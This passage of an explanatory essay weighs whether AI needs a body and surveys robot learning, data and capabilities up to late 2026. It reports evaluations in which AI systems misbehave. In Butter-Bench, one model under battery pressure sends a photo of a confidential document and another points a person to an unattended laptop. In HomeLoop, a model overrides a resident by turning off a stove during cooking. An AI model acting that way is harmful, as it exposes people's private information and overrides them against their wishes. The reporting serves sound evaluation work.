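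In 2025 Brooks conceded the general point. His concession is especially significant because he had argued for the other side the longest. He wrote that language models had become proficient with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world", which everyone had thought necessary, and that the change had been "head spinning" for most researchers, including him. He still thinks the models confabulate a great deal.

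In 2026 it became harder to maintain that the models were fluent but not especially intelligent. The Decoder reported that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, Anthropic announced that an internal model had found, with no human input, the core of a method that refutes a central assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. METR, which measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour on its mostly software-based tasks. In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set.

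These systems are still worse than good professionals at some desk work. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November that none of six recent models met its standard for staff on any task taken from its own work. The models relied on existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A person with those faults would need more practice or a better supervisor, and it is hard to see why a robot body would help an AI system overcome them.

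However, developers train many current models not only on text but also on images and on the results of programs the models run. The success of these models shows that a machine does not need a body, but leaves open whether it needs some contact with a world outside its text.

### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept the old argument that symbols must get their meaning from something outside themselves, but deny that this has to be the physical world. A file system, a website or a game can also have consistent rules and respond when an agent gets something wrong. Etzioni made a related case against Brooks in 1993.

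They extract four properties from five published definitions of intelligence and count an agent as intelligent if it has all four. They then ask whether each property needs grounding and whether it needs a body.

An agent with a goal must rank some states of the world above others. A system that has only learned which symbols tend to follow which has no reason to prefer one symbol to another, so Ma and Narayanan think the ranking must come from something the symbols refer to. They consider the theory that only living things can be motivated, because only they have to keep themselves alive. They answer that survival is one very difficult goal in a very demanding environment, and that a sufficiently difficult goal in a sufficiently rich digital environment should work as well.

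The next property is prediction, which in their view needs no grounding. Language models learned from the statistics of text to predict it well enough to pass for people in conversation.

Understanding cause and effect is different, because an agent cannot learn from correlations what would happen if it did something new. It has to act, see the result and adjust, which requires an environment with stable rules. A program that edits a file, runs it and reads the error message is in such an environment. Ma and Narayanan note that language models improve a good deal when developers let them use tools this way.

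Learning from experience combines a way of telling good outcomes from bad, which they have already traced to grounding, with a way of moving towards the good ones. Reinforcement learning has supplied the second for decades. Programs have taught themselves to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing without a physical board or pieces.

Ma and Narayanan imagine, for example, a language model on a server that is told to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The model looks for paid work such as fixing code, writes small programs to sell, tracks which activity pays best, and shifts its effort there. A cooperative person transfers money and gets the model past identity checks, but only on its instructions.

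The conclusion that intelligence doesn't need a body looks right, but the events of 2026 support it better than the argument does. The argument's first problem is that its definition of intelligence lists four properties and leaves out breadth. Several of the five definitions mention breadth, and believers in bodies say a machine without one will lack it. A program that teaches itself chess has all four listed properties, because it has a goal, predicts its opponent, finds out what its moves lead to and improves with practice, yet no one thinks it is generally intelligent.

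"Grounding" is also a weaker requirement than the title suggests. If human ratings of a chatbot's answers count as grounding, as Ma and Narayanan say they do, then nearly every useful AI system is grounded. They discuss whether text alone could ground meaning and conclude that their case does not depend on the answer. But if it can, then a language model trained only on text would meet the requirement, and "intelligence requires grounding" would rule out hardly anything.

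Their imagined agent also depends on a person with a body whenever an online task requires one. This limits what the agent can do, which is a separate matter from whether it can think.

Finally, they concede more than they need to. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in machines with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. So far, the opposite has happened. They also accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, and here their opponents have a stronger case.

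### What a body might still teach

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, point out that text depends on other people's bodily experience. If a language model is asked whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, any explanation it gives goes back to people who ate bananas of that colour and were fine. Language also leaves things out. "A room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, but doesn't specify how much of a mess there is or whether a person could get to the window.

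The first half of this is true, but it doesn't support the claim that AI needs a body to be intelligent. If people can write down what they learned through their bodies, a machine can learn it without having a body. Harnad's zebra example is similar, except that Harnad thought the learner must have seen a horse. Text even carries some spatial information. In a 2024 study cited by Ma and Narayanan, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that when a language model processes the name of a place, its internal activity contains a rough estimate of the place's location.

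The second half is harder to answer. People often write down locations on a map, but they don't usually write down how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato. Ma and Narayanan reply to the worry about lost detail with the sampling theorem, under which one can rebuild a continuous signal exactly from measurements taken at more than twice its highest frequency. Sound up to 20,000 cycles a second, for example, needs a little over 40,000 measurements a second. The theorem shows that digital recordings can be good enough, but it doesn't help with information that no one has recorded.

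Tan and Jaiswal argue separately that no agreed test for general intelligence exists, and that most experts will be convinced only when a robot copes with ordinary life for a long time. That may be a good forecast, but it concerns how people would recognise general intelligence rather than how a machine would acquire it. They also count a robot's everyday tasks as part of general intelligence, so a system without a body cannot meet their definition, however well it thinks.

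Acting may teach things that watching does not. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, rely on a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens on a carousel. In each pair, one kitten turned the carousel by walking, while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. The passenger lacked the connection between its own movements and the changes in what it saw.

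The experiment is good evidence about how kittens learn to guide their movements by sight, but it hardly supports any conclusions about algebra. It gives a reason to doubt that a robot can learn to handle objects just by watching videos. A lack of physical practice matters less for a system with no limbs, though it might still leave the system with a poor sense of how objects behave when pushed.

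Paolo and colleagues also object that language models are static, because developers train them once on a fixed collection of data and the models do not learn from experience afterwards. This is a fair criticism, but a body is not the only way to address it. Paolo and colleagues' own definition of an embodied agent includes a network router that senses traffic and adapts to it, though a router needs no moving parts to do this. By that definition, Ma and Narayanan's agent on a server would also have a body, and much of the disagreement would disappear.

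Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that an intelligent machine needs a world model. A world model is a learned ability to predict how a situation will change, including as a result of the machine's own actions. The machine would try out possible actions on the model and choose the one with the best predicted result. It would predict the important features of a scene and leave out details that do not matter, such as the exact movement of every leaf. LeCun thinks that systems trained mainly on text will not acquire such a model. Tan and Jaiswal, who favor embodiment, observe that he hardly mentions it as a requirement, though people often count him among its supporters. Even if he is right that text is not enough, a body might still be optional, because a machine could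 learn a world model largely from video and simulation. Programs have already learned something about gravity from images alone.

A more speculative view is that the first fully general AI will resemble a robot foundation model more than a chatbot. Some people who work on robot safety give two reasons. First, robot data are scarce and mistakes are expensive, so robotics companies have a strong incentive to invent methods that learn from few examples and keep learning on the job. Second, once robots handle objects well, the handling may itself become a rich source of knowledge, as it seems to be for children. Only the second reason is an argument for bodies, since the first would apply equally to any field with little data. So far, however, robot models have mostly built on what other models learned from the web, with much less transfer in the other direction.

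### The versions that remain

Around 1990, Brooks and others held that a machine could not reach language and abstract reasoning through typed input and output, and would first have to develop the skills of an animal. Language models refuted this version of the idea by reaching both while robots still struggled with laundry. It is refuted even though the models learned from people who have bodies, because the claim was about what the machine itself needs.

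A weaker version says that machines without bodies will improve a lot but stall before they match people at everything. Nobody has refuted this, since no system yet does match people at everything, but it is unsupported. Its supporters have not identified an intellectual ability that has stopped improving for lack of a body, and several abilities they might once have named have since improved a great deal. The related claim that a machine without a body only imitates understanding is harder to test, because its defenders can accept any performance and still deny that there is understanding behind it. That claim makes little difference to the question of danger, because a system that only imitates a skilled hacker can still break into a hospital's computers.

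The embodiment hypothesis, that a body makes some learning more efficient, is still plausible. Intuitive physics and some kinds of spatial reasoning seem the most likely to benefit. Ma and Narayanan accept the hypothesis for physical intuition but don't measure how large the advantage is. Researchers could measure it by training two copies of a model on equal amounts of data, one on video of objects and the other on the experience of moving similar objects with a robot arm. They would then test both copies on unfamiliar physical problems that involve no robot. If the copy trained with the arm did much better, it would be worth testing whether the advantage extended to anything else, such as planning or mathematics.

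## Why is controlling a body hard for a machine?

Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

Like Brooks, Moravec explained this paradox with evolution. Sight and movement have been evolving for about a billion years, so people do both extremely well without noticing any effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in his view it seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it.

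A skill's evolutionary age cannot fully explain why it is hard for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that evolution kept improving it. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Erdil adds that people judge a task to be hard when the best performers are far better than everyone else. Picking up a cup seems easy because nearly everyone can do it, whereas mathematicians differ enormously in what they produce. He predicted that AI would automate much of mathematics and software engineering before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Two years later, he looks right about mathematics and software.

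However, nobody has properly tested the paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that it mostly describes which tasks AI researchers choose to work on. Researchers are bored by the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and they mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the paradox look like a general rule. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning rapidly improved object recognition around 2012. The essay concludes that people who expect robotics to stay hard are taking "false comfort" from the paradox.

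The essay is right that the paradox is not a law, although it was too sceptical about machine reasoning, given the mathematical results of 2026. An engineer can't use a task's evolutionary age to predict how long it will take to automate, so it is more useful to look at what a robot has to do.

### Picking up a cup

A robot's software runs in a loop. It reads the cameras and joint sensors, chooses a movement, sends commands to the motors, and reads the sensors again to measure the result.

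*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot from the company Physical Intelligence. It has a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, and two arms, each with six joints and a two-fingered gripper. Fifty times a second, the software has to set 18 or 19 numbers: twelve joint positions, two gripper positions, three speeds for the base, and one or two positions for the torso. For a two-minute job, it has to set more than 100,000 numbers.

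Suppose someone asks this robot to put a cup in the sink. The model looks at the camera images and produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the cup". It then outputs a short run of target positions, and a much simpler controller moves each joint towards its target, roughly according to the rule

motor effort = *a* × (target − position) − *b* × speed

The first term acts like a spring that pulls harder the further the joint is from its target, and the second slows the joint so it doesn't overshoot. No other part of this robot plans a path or checks for collisions, so if the model outputs a bad target, the arm still moves to it.

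The joints also have to work together. On a 70-centimetre arm, an error of one degree at the shoulder moves the hand by more than a centimetre, enough to miss the handle of a cup. The other joints can make up for the error, but moving each one also changes the angle of the hand.

As the hand gets close, it starts to hide the cup from the camera on the robot's body. Cameras on the wrists help, though they can't see the far side of the cup. Black and colleagues report that their robot had trouble wiping up a spill when its own arm blocked the view.

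Once the fingers touch the cup, forces matter as well as positions. Friction lets each finger hold up a weight of at most μ*N*, where *N* is how hard it squeezes and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. Two fingers can lift a cup of weight *W* only if 2μ*N* is at least *W*. Suppose a cup of water has a mass of 300 grams, so it weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must squeeze with about 3 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.25, each finger needs about 6, and a paper cup might collapse. A camera image gives only a rough idea of the cup's weight, slipperiness or stiffness. If the robot guesses wrong and the cup slips out, it falls 20 centimetres in a fifth of a second, or ten turns of the loop.

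A robot can't undo breaking a cup, whereas a language model can discard a bad draft and a crashed program can usually be run again. Smaller mistakes can lead to more mistakes. If the robot only knocks the cup over, it has to pick up a cup lying on its side, which may never have happened in its training examples. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from anything it has practised.

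### How a robot foundation model learns to move

Robotics companies now mostly train a model instead of trying to write rules for every kind of cup. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) compares Google's RT-2 of July 2023 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that first showed how much a single general model could do. The model π0.5 came out less than two years after RT-2. It is no longer the newest, but it is a good example because Black and colleagues explain in detail how they trained it.

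Developers of vision-language-action models start from a model trained on web images and text, then add recordings of robots controlled remotely by people. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that these recordings are scarce because each one requires a robot and a person's time, the controls are clumsy, and the operator often cannot feel what the robot is touching. As he understands it, only a fraction of them turn out to be useful.

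Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including robot arms fixed to surfaces in other homes, laboratory robots that folded shirts or ground coffee beans, and captioned pictures and questions about images from the web. People had divided long robot jobs into labelled steps so that the model could learn that "clean the bedroom" involves steps like "pick up the pillow".

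To train one model on all of this, the researchers turned everything into tokens, the small units that a language model predicts one after another. A compression program converted each run of movements into a short series of tokens, so the model could learn to predict movements the same way it predicts the words of a caption. This made training efficient, but producing movements one token at a time is slow, which is a problem when a robot has to react quickly, such as when a cup is slipping from its grip.

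In the second phase, they therefore added an "action expert", a smaller component that produces a whole sequence of movements at once. They trained it by mixing recorded movements with random noise and teaching it which way to change the mixture to get back to the recording. When the robot is working, the action expert turns pure noise into usable movements in ten steps. This method also helps when a task can be done well in several ways. If some operators reached round a bottle from the left and others from the right, a model that learned the average might knock the bottle over, while the action expert can produce a reach from one side.

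The researchers tested how much each source of training data mattered by leaving it out. Without the recordings from other kinds of robot, π0.5 got much worse at household tasks, so it must have learned something about movement from machines with different bodies. Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to those tasks, but it made the robot worse at choosing the next step and at finding a named object of a kind that wasn't in the robot recordings. The model seems to have learned more from the web about what things are and what to do with them than about how to move.

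The model also generally performed better when its training data came from more locations. Black and colleagues trained versions of it on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of examples the same, and tested them in rooms absent from that data. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms.

### How much robot data there is

The obvious next step is to collect far more data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings Goldberg knew of amounted to about one year. The 100,000-year estimate is plausible, since Potter reports that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and reading 15 trillion tokens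 at 250 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 85,000 years.

The amount of data has grown since then, though much of the growth is in recordings that do not come from robots. The Chinese company Xiaomi recorded people using hand-held grippers with cameras to do many kinds of tasks (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026). The chip company NVIDIA has filmed people's work from their own point of view while tracking their heads and hands. It released a tenth of this collection in November 2026 (O'Shei, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, 2026). In September 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI found that recordings of actual robots were still much scarcer, at least among those that anyone can download.

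| Collection | Hours | Years, day and night | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large vision-language model | about 880 million | 100,000 | Goldberg |
| NVIDIA's video of people, with tracking | 1 million | 114 | O’Shei |
| Xiaomi's recordings with hand-held grippers | over 100,000 | 11 | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| Xiaomi's recordings of its own robots | over 7,200 | 0.8 | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
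| Largest open set of robot recordings | 3,500 | 0.4 | Understanding AI |

Goldberg remarked that at the rate of 2025, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much robot data as ChatGPT had text. This shows how large the gap was, but it is a poor forecast because the rate was bound to rise. 조 (2026), in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화*, reports that a single American customer of the video-analysis company Twelve Labs was asking it to process at least 7.3 million hours of video a year, or more than 800 years' worth, for robot training. Robots also may not need as much data as language models did, since they start from models that have already learned from the web.

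Xiaomi's experiments suggest that more data would still help a lot. The researchers trained versions of their model on a sample of about 20,000 hours, and on a half, a quarter and an eighth of it. With the two smallest amounts, the model began to memorise its examples and got worse at predicting new ones. Making the model four times bigger helped less than giving it more data. The researchers concluded that the amount of data was probably the main bottleneck.

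But hours are a crude measure of training data. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of recordings in four years from machines that sort packages. This is far more than the one year he gives for the largest teleoperated collection, but nearly all of it is about packages, so a robot would not learn much from it about making a bed. Goldberg hopes companies can start with narrow jobs like this and gradually expand into related ones, using what their working robots record. Ambi's machines combine learning with conventional engineering, and people still help when a machine drops a package, which happens a few times an hour.

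### Can a robot learn to feel from video?

In 2025 Brooks criticised the humanoid robot companies Figure and Tesla for planning to teach robots manual skills from video of people at work. He thinks more video will not be enough because it leaves out touch, which he considers essential. He argued that machine learning had succeeded with speech, images and text because people already had good ways of recording them, such as writing and the methods telephone engineers developed for speech. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back.

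A lot of information is missing as a result. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of them detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, a warning that a robot needs when it lifts a wet cup. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

Brooks cites as evidence two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the match the right way round. She eventually lights one, but takes four times as long.

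The videos show how heavily people rely on touch, even when they can see well. The videos are weaker evidence about robots, which might manage with other methods. π0.5 gets camera images and the positions of its own moving parts, but no touch signals. It has still hung up towels and made beds in homes that were new to it. Brooks could reply that these jobs don't need much precision or force. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding a towel takes little force and that an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Holson's suggestions for harder tests include hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and having a robot clean peanut butter off its own hand.

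Developers argue that video is plentiful and that people's hands are similar enough to a robot's for robots to learn from it. Figure says that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so it can learn directly from everyday video. *EgoScale* (2026) makes a more modest claim and supports it with measurements. The paper describes a model trained on 20,854 hours of video of people using their hands, then on a much smaller set of matching human and robot recordings. Each doubling of the video reduced the model's errors in predicting movements by about the same amount, and models with lower errors also did better on real robots.

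This is good evidence that robots can learn a lot about handling objects from video. But on the same trend, going from 20,000 hours to 40,000 improves results only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The trend also doesn't show whether progress would stop early on tasks that depend mainly on feel. O'Shei, who is enthusiastic about NVIDIA's collection, acknowledges that video lacks touch and the forces at the joints.

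Brooks leaves open the possibility that machines will learn dexterity. He praises an MIT project in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and has touch sensors, so the recordings include touch as well as movement. If recordings like these helped a great deal, Brooks would have been right that video alone is not enough, but developers would also know what data to collect next. His forecast that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away is therefore less certain than his argument that touch matters.

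### Planning, moving about and handling

Controlling a body involves at least three abilities: deciding what to do, getting around, and handling objects. Machines have made very uneven progress on them.

Planning improves along with language models. When Black and colleagues had GPT-4 choose their robot's steps without training it on robot data, it did worse than every other method they tried. Newer general-purpose models plan much better. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra control of a cheap robot arm, some brushes and paint, and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, called the result after five rounds "astonishingly good". Painting probably suits such a model, because it can look at the picture between attempts and a slightly misplaced brushstroke does little damage. Still, the result suggests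 that working out what a robot should do is becoming the easier part of controlling it.

Some machines, such as small drones, can move around more easily than others. A small drone usually has four rotors and steers by changing their speeds. In flight it touches only air, and its main task is to avoid hitting anything. Goldberg says simulation works well for training robots to fly, so a developer can let a virtual drone crash as often as necessary.

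A car has even fewer controls, but driving took much longer to automate. Waymo began testing on public roads more than fifteen years ago. It now runs robot taxis in several American cities, though people can still guide a car remotely when it meets something unfamiliar. Moving the car is less difficult than coping with other road users and keeping everyone safe. Someone who wanted to use a vehicle as a weapon would not need it to drive that safely.

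Walking involves many joints and repeated contact with the ground, but developers have largely learned to teach it in simulation too. Figure had a virtual copy of its robot try to walk millions of times while a program scored each attempt. This produced what the company called years of experience in a few hours, and the same model could then make a real robot walk. Understanding AI reports that practically every humanoid company now does this. After the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, a model from the robotics company Skild could control a four-legged robot even when engineers had sawn its legs in half.

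The same method works much less well for handling objects. A robot moving at random may try a million times without hammering in a nail, so it has no success to learn from. In a 2017 experiment, researchers gave a simulated robot points for small steps towards the goal, and it needed 50 hours of training to learn to hammer. With 25 human demonstrations instead, it needed about six. Simulators are also poor at modelling friction and materials that bend. According to Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

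Some researchers think varied enough simulations can overcome this. A group at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model in 94,200 simulated settings, and it could then put a real apple on a real plate. But they tried it only on rigid and hinged objects, and they describe cloth, rope, food and tight-fitting parts as unsolved. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the path of language models, with imitation on a huge scale followed by practice in simulation. If he is right, robots could quickly get better at handling objects once models have learned enough from demonstrations to succeed some of the time.

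People can also make a job easier instead of making the robot more skilful. Brooks notes that the packaging for online orders has become softer, partly so that suction cups can grip it more easily. A robot needs far less dexterity in a warehouse full of such packages than in a kitchen, and the same would be true in a factory designed for robots from the start.

The difficulty of giving machines dexterity therefore protects against some dangerous machines more than others. It does little to limit drones or driverless vehicles, including armed ones, because they don't need hands. It matters much more for an AI that would have to do without human labour, because power stations and data centres need electricians, mechanics and plumbers to keep them running, and most of the equipment these workers repair was designed for human hands.

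## What can robots do at the end of 2026, and how many are there?

At the end of 2026, robots can do many kinds of physical jobs some of the time and a few narrow ones almost every time. They do best in places where they have practised or that people have set up for them. An electrician may work in a different building every day, so a robot's success rate in unfamiliar places is a better guide than its best score to which workers it could replace.

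### In unfamiliar places

A simulated test from November shows how much a change of home can affect a robot's performance. In *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's language model Gemma directed a household robot and the home's connected devices. The researchers chose 174 combinations of home and task, across ten homes, that a scripted program could complete. Gemma passed 42% of them, compared with 60% on the same tasks in the home used for the main test. It also broke rules about when to step in, which it had never done in the main home. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers tried a task involving a resident cooking, Gemma switched off the stove while the person was using it.

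Real robots show a similar drop. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (June 2026) tested a robot foundation model that had been given extra training on each task, first with the same robot and workspace used in training. When the robot, the workspace or the placement of the objects changed, success fell from 58% to 24% on the harder tasks and from 67% to 43% on towel folding.

The best evidence that robots can go beyond their training comes from Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which describes a successor to π0.5. The company asked the new model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company could find only two similar examples in its own recordings, both of a robot closing an air fryer. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several coached attempts, the team could train a planner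 to give the instructions in the person's place.

The same model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had never recorded those arms folding laundry. The Decoder gives its success rate as 80%. According to Physical Intelligence, skilled human operators with an average of 375 hours' practice at controlling robots remotely did about equally well the first time they tried the arms. The company was testing its own product, but it also published the failed attempt with the sweet potato.

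Success also varies widely from one job to another. *PyRUA-REAL* (November 2026) tested programs that controlled a simulated robot on 32 tasks, with the objects in arrangements new to the programs. The researchers then improved the programs and tested them again.

| Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59% | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86% |
| Fasten screws | 9% | 82% |
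| Fold clothes | 41% | 59% |
| Make toast | 29% | 29% |
| Plug in a charger | 11% | 23% |
| Insert a key | 0% | 18% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

Few people would expect a robot that can fasten a screw to have trouble plugging in a charger, because a person who can fasten a screw can nearly always plug in a charger too. A video of a robot fastening a screw would therefore give viewers a false impression of how well it can plug in a charger.

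It is also hard to tell which robot model is best. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compares three public rankings and finds no model that leads all of them. Independent tests on real robots are expensive, partly because somebody has to put everything back after each attempt. One ranking relies on volunteers to compare pairs of models, and some teams did not finish their comparisons. NVIDIA staff run another ranking in simulation, and the company's model ranks first. The older π0.5 came second there, which suggests that robot models go out of date more slowly than language models.

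### Where robots already work

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence on 14 robot tasks for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. They judged only two to be in full commercial use: picking and placing varied items in warehouses, and inspecting things underwater. Food delivery and carrying people around large buildings had reached limited trials with real customers. The other ten were still mostly in the laboratory.

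Amazon's Vulcan, a stationary robot arm, handles items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person for items it cannot manage. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. But Vulcan works in an area without people, and items are brought to it.

The household jobs that robots were closest to being ready for were folding laundry and tidying bedrooms. Robots from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough, though towels are much alike. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots had also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home new to them.

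The best-known humanoids had demonstrated less. In an hour-long unedited video, Figure's robot sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Tesla's Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin, but did not first close the bag or take it out of an indoor bin. 1X's Neo, which costs $20,000, watered plants in a demonstration that did not appear to be autonomous. No robot had assembled a whole piece of flat-pack furniture, and no general-purpose robot had cooked a plate of pasta.

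Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is getting robots to cope with new objects, places and tasks without a lot of retraining. Most robots in the review were three to ten times slower than people. Speed matters less in their view, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and few people mind if it folds the laundry slowly while they are out.

Many robots still depend on people out of sight. Black (2026) writes in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that in staged videos of humanoids "there is usually a human with a remote control", or else the robot is repeating a fixed program. Robots in paid work seem to need less help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a folding robot at a commercial laundry worked by itself 92% of the time. The robot's operator says on Physical Intelligence's website that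 remote specialists still step in. At 92% autonomy, one specialist could in theory look after twelve robots, as long as no two needed help at once.

### Ten jobs in a row

A success rate of 90% sounds high, but it is too low for a robot that has to do a list of jobs without supervision. If each job succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that *n* jobs in a row all succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For ten jobs this gives:

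| Success on each job | All ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so failing at one job does not make the robot more likely to fail at the next. It also assumes that the robot cannot recover from a mistake. Neither assumption holds for real robots.

Suppose a robot does every job correctly in nine homes out of ten but fails every job in the tenth because the rooms are too dark for its cameras. Its average success rate is 90%, and it completes a list of ten jobs in 90% of homes. If each job instead had an independent 10% chance of failure, the robot would complete the list in only about 35% of homes. Clustered failures are easier to deal with because the owner of the dark home finds out on the first day and sends the robot back.

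Recovering from failures can help even more. If a robot has a 90% chance of success on each try, notices every failure and gets one retry per job, it completes each job 99% of the time and all ten jobs 90% of the time. Rivière and Denain observed that π0.5 often failed to tidy something on its first try, yet they rated bedroom tidying among the most advanced household tasks. A robot can retry after dropping a towel but not after dropping and breaking a glass, and it won't retry if it fails to detect the failure.

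Warehouses can use imperfect robots because employees can help when a robot fails. A robot with a 99% success rate needs help with about ten of every 1,000 items it handles, so one employee can assist several robots. A robot that works where nobody can help it needs to be far more reliable, or much better at recovering from failures.

### Language models in charge of a robot

When a language model directs a robot, it may only have to choose actions, such as driving forward 20 centimetres, while other software carries them out. Tests of this setup can measure the model's judgement separately from the robot's dexterity.

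*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models by having each control a small wheeled robot with a tray but no arms. The full task was to deliver butter to someone in an office. The study also tested parts of that task separately, such as finding the packages by the door, working out which one probably held butter, and waiting until the customer had taken the butter. Each model tried each task five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time. Three people who didn't know the building averaged 95% when they controlled the same robot with the same tools.

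The models were worst at dealing with people. In one task, the customer had left the desk marked on the map, and no model detected this in any attempt. In another, the robot running Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove off to recharge six seconds later. Five attempts per task are too few to rank the models reliably, but the gap between model and human performance is too wide to be chance.

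Sharrock and colleagues also put the models under pressure. They let the battery run low, made the model believe its charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of an unattended laptop showing a confidential document. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. The researchers caution that it may not have understood the document was confidential, in which case the low battery may not have influenced its decision. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused to send a picture but told the person where to find the open laptop, which would have been just as useful to a thief.

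All of these models are now more than a year old, and two Anthropic experiments show how much can change in that time. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, formed two teams and programmed a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude's help took about half as long as the other. Claude could not do the work alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

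In June, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) published a sequel to *Project Fetch* in which they gave the job to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Four of the tasks, including connecting to the camera, had taken the two human teams 361 and 181 minutes. Opus 4.7 averaged less than ten minutes on the same tasks over three runs.

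Claude still did not fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball, then knocked it with too little control to bring it back. The volunteers' programs had also failed, though people steering the dog by hand could nudge the ball back, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. The speed comparison makes Claude look somewhat better than it should because the volunteers were beginners. The large improvement was in Claude's ability to get an unfamiliar machine working. The dog came with software for walking, and none of the tasks required Claude to write its own.

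Language models have more trouble when they direct a robot's hands. In *CAPEX* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 20 tries at each task in a simulated kitchen. It put a mug in place under a coffee machine three times, moved an object from the counter to a cabinet twice, and never moved one from a drawer to the counter. When the researchers used a method that adapts the model's reasoning to its experience, successes rose to 6, 12 and 13, respectively. The cost per successful move to the cabinet fell from $14.57 to $1.43.

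Tests from November suggest that a good demonstration helps too. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), language models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on eight simulated tasks, even though every object differed from the one in the demonstration. But a typical attempt with GPT-6.1-Sol took 6.4 minutes, and the robot spent about 80% of that time waiting for the model to respond. Such delays matter less when a robot can work unattended, but they rule out tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

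### How many humanoids there are

Most robots are not humanoids. Amazon alone has deployed more than a million robots, most of them with limited autonomy. Analysts count humanoids separately because companies hope to put them straight into jobs and buildings designed for people.

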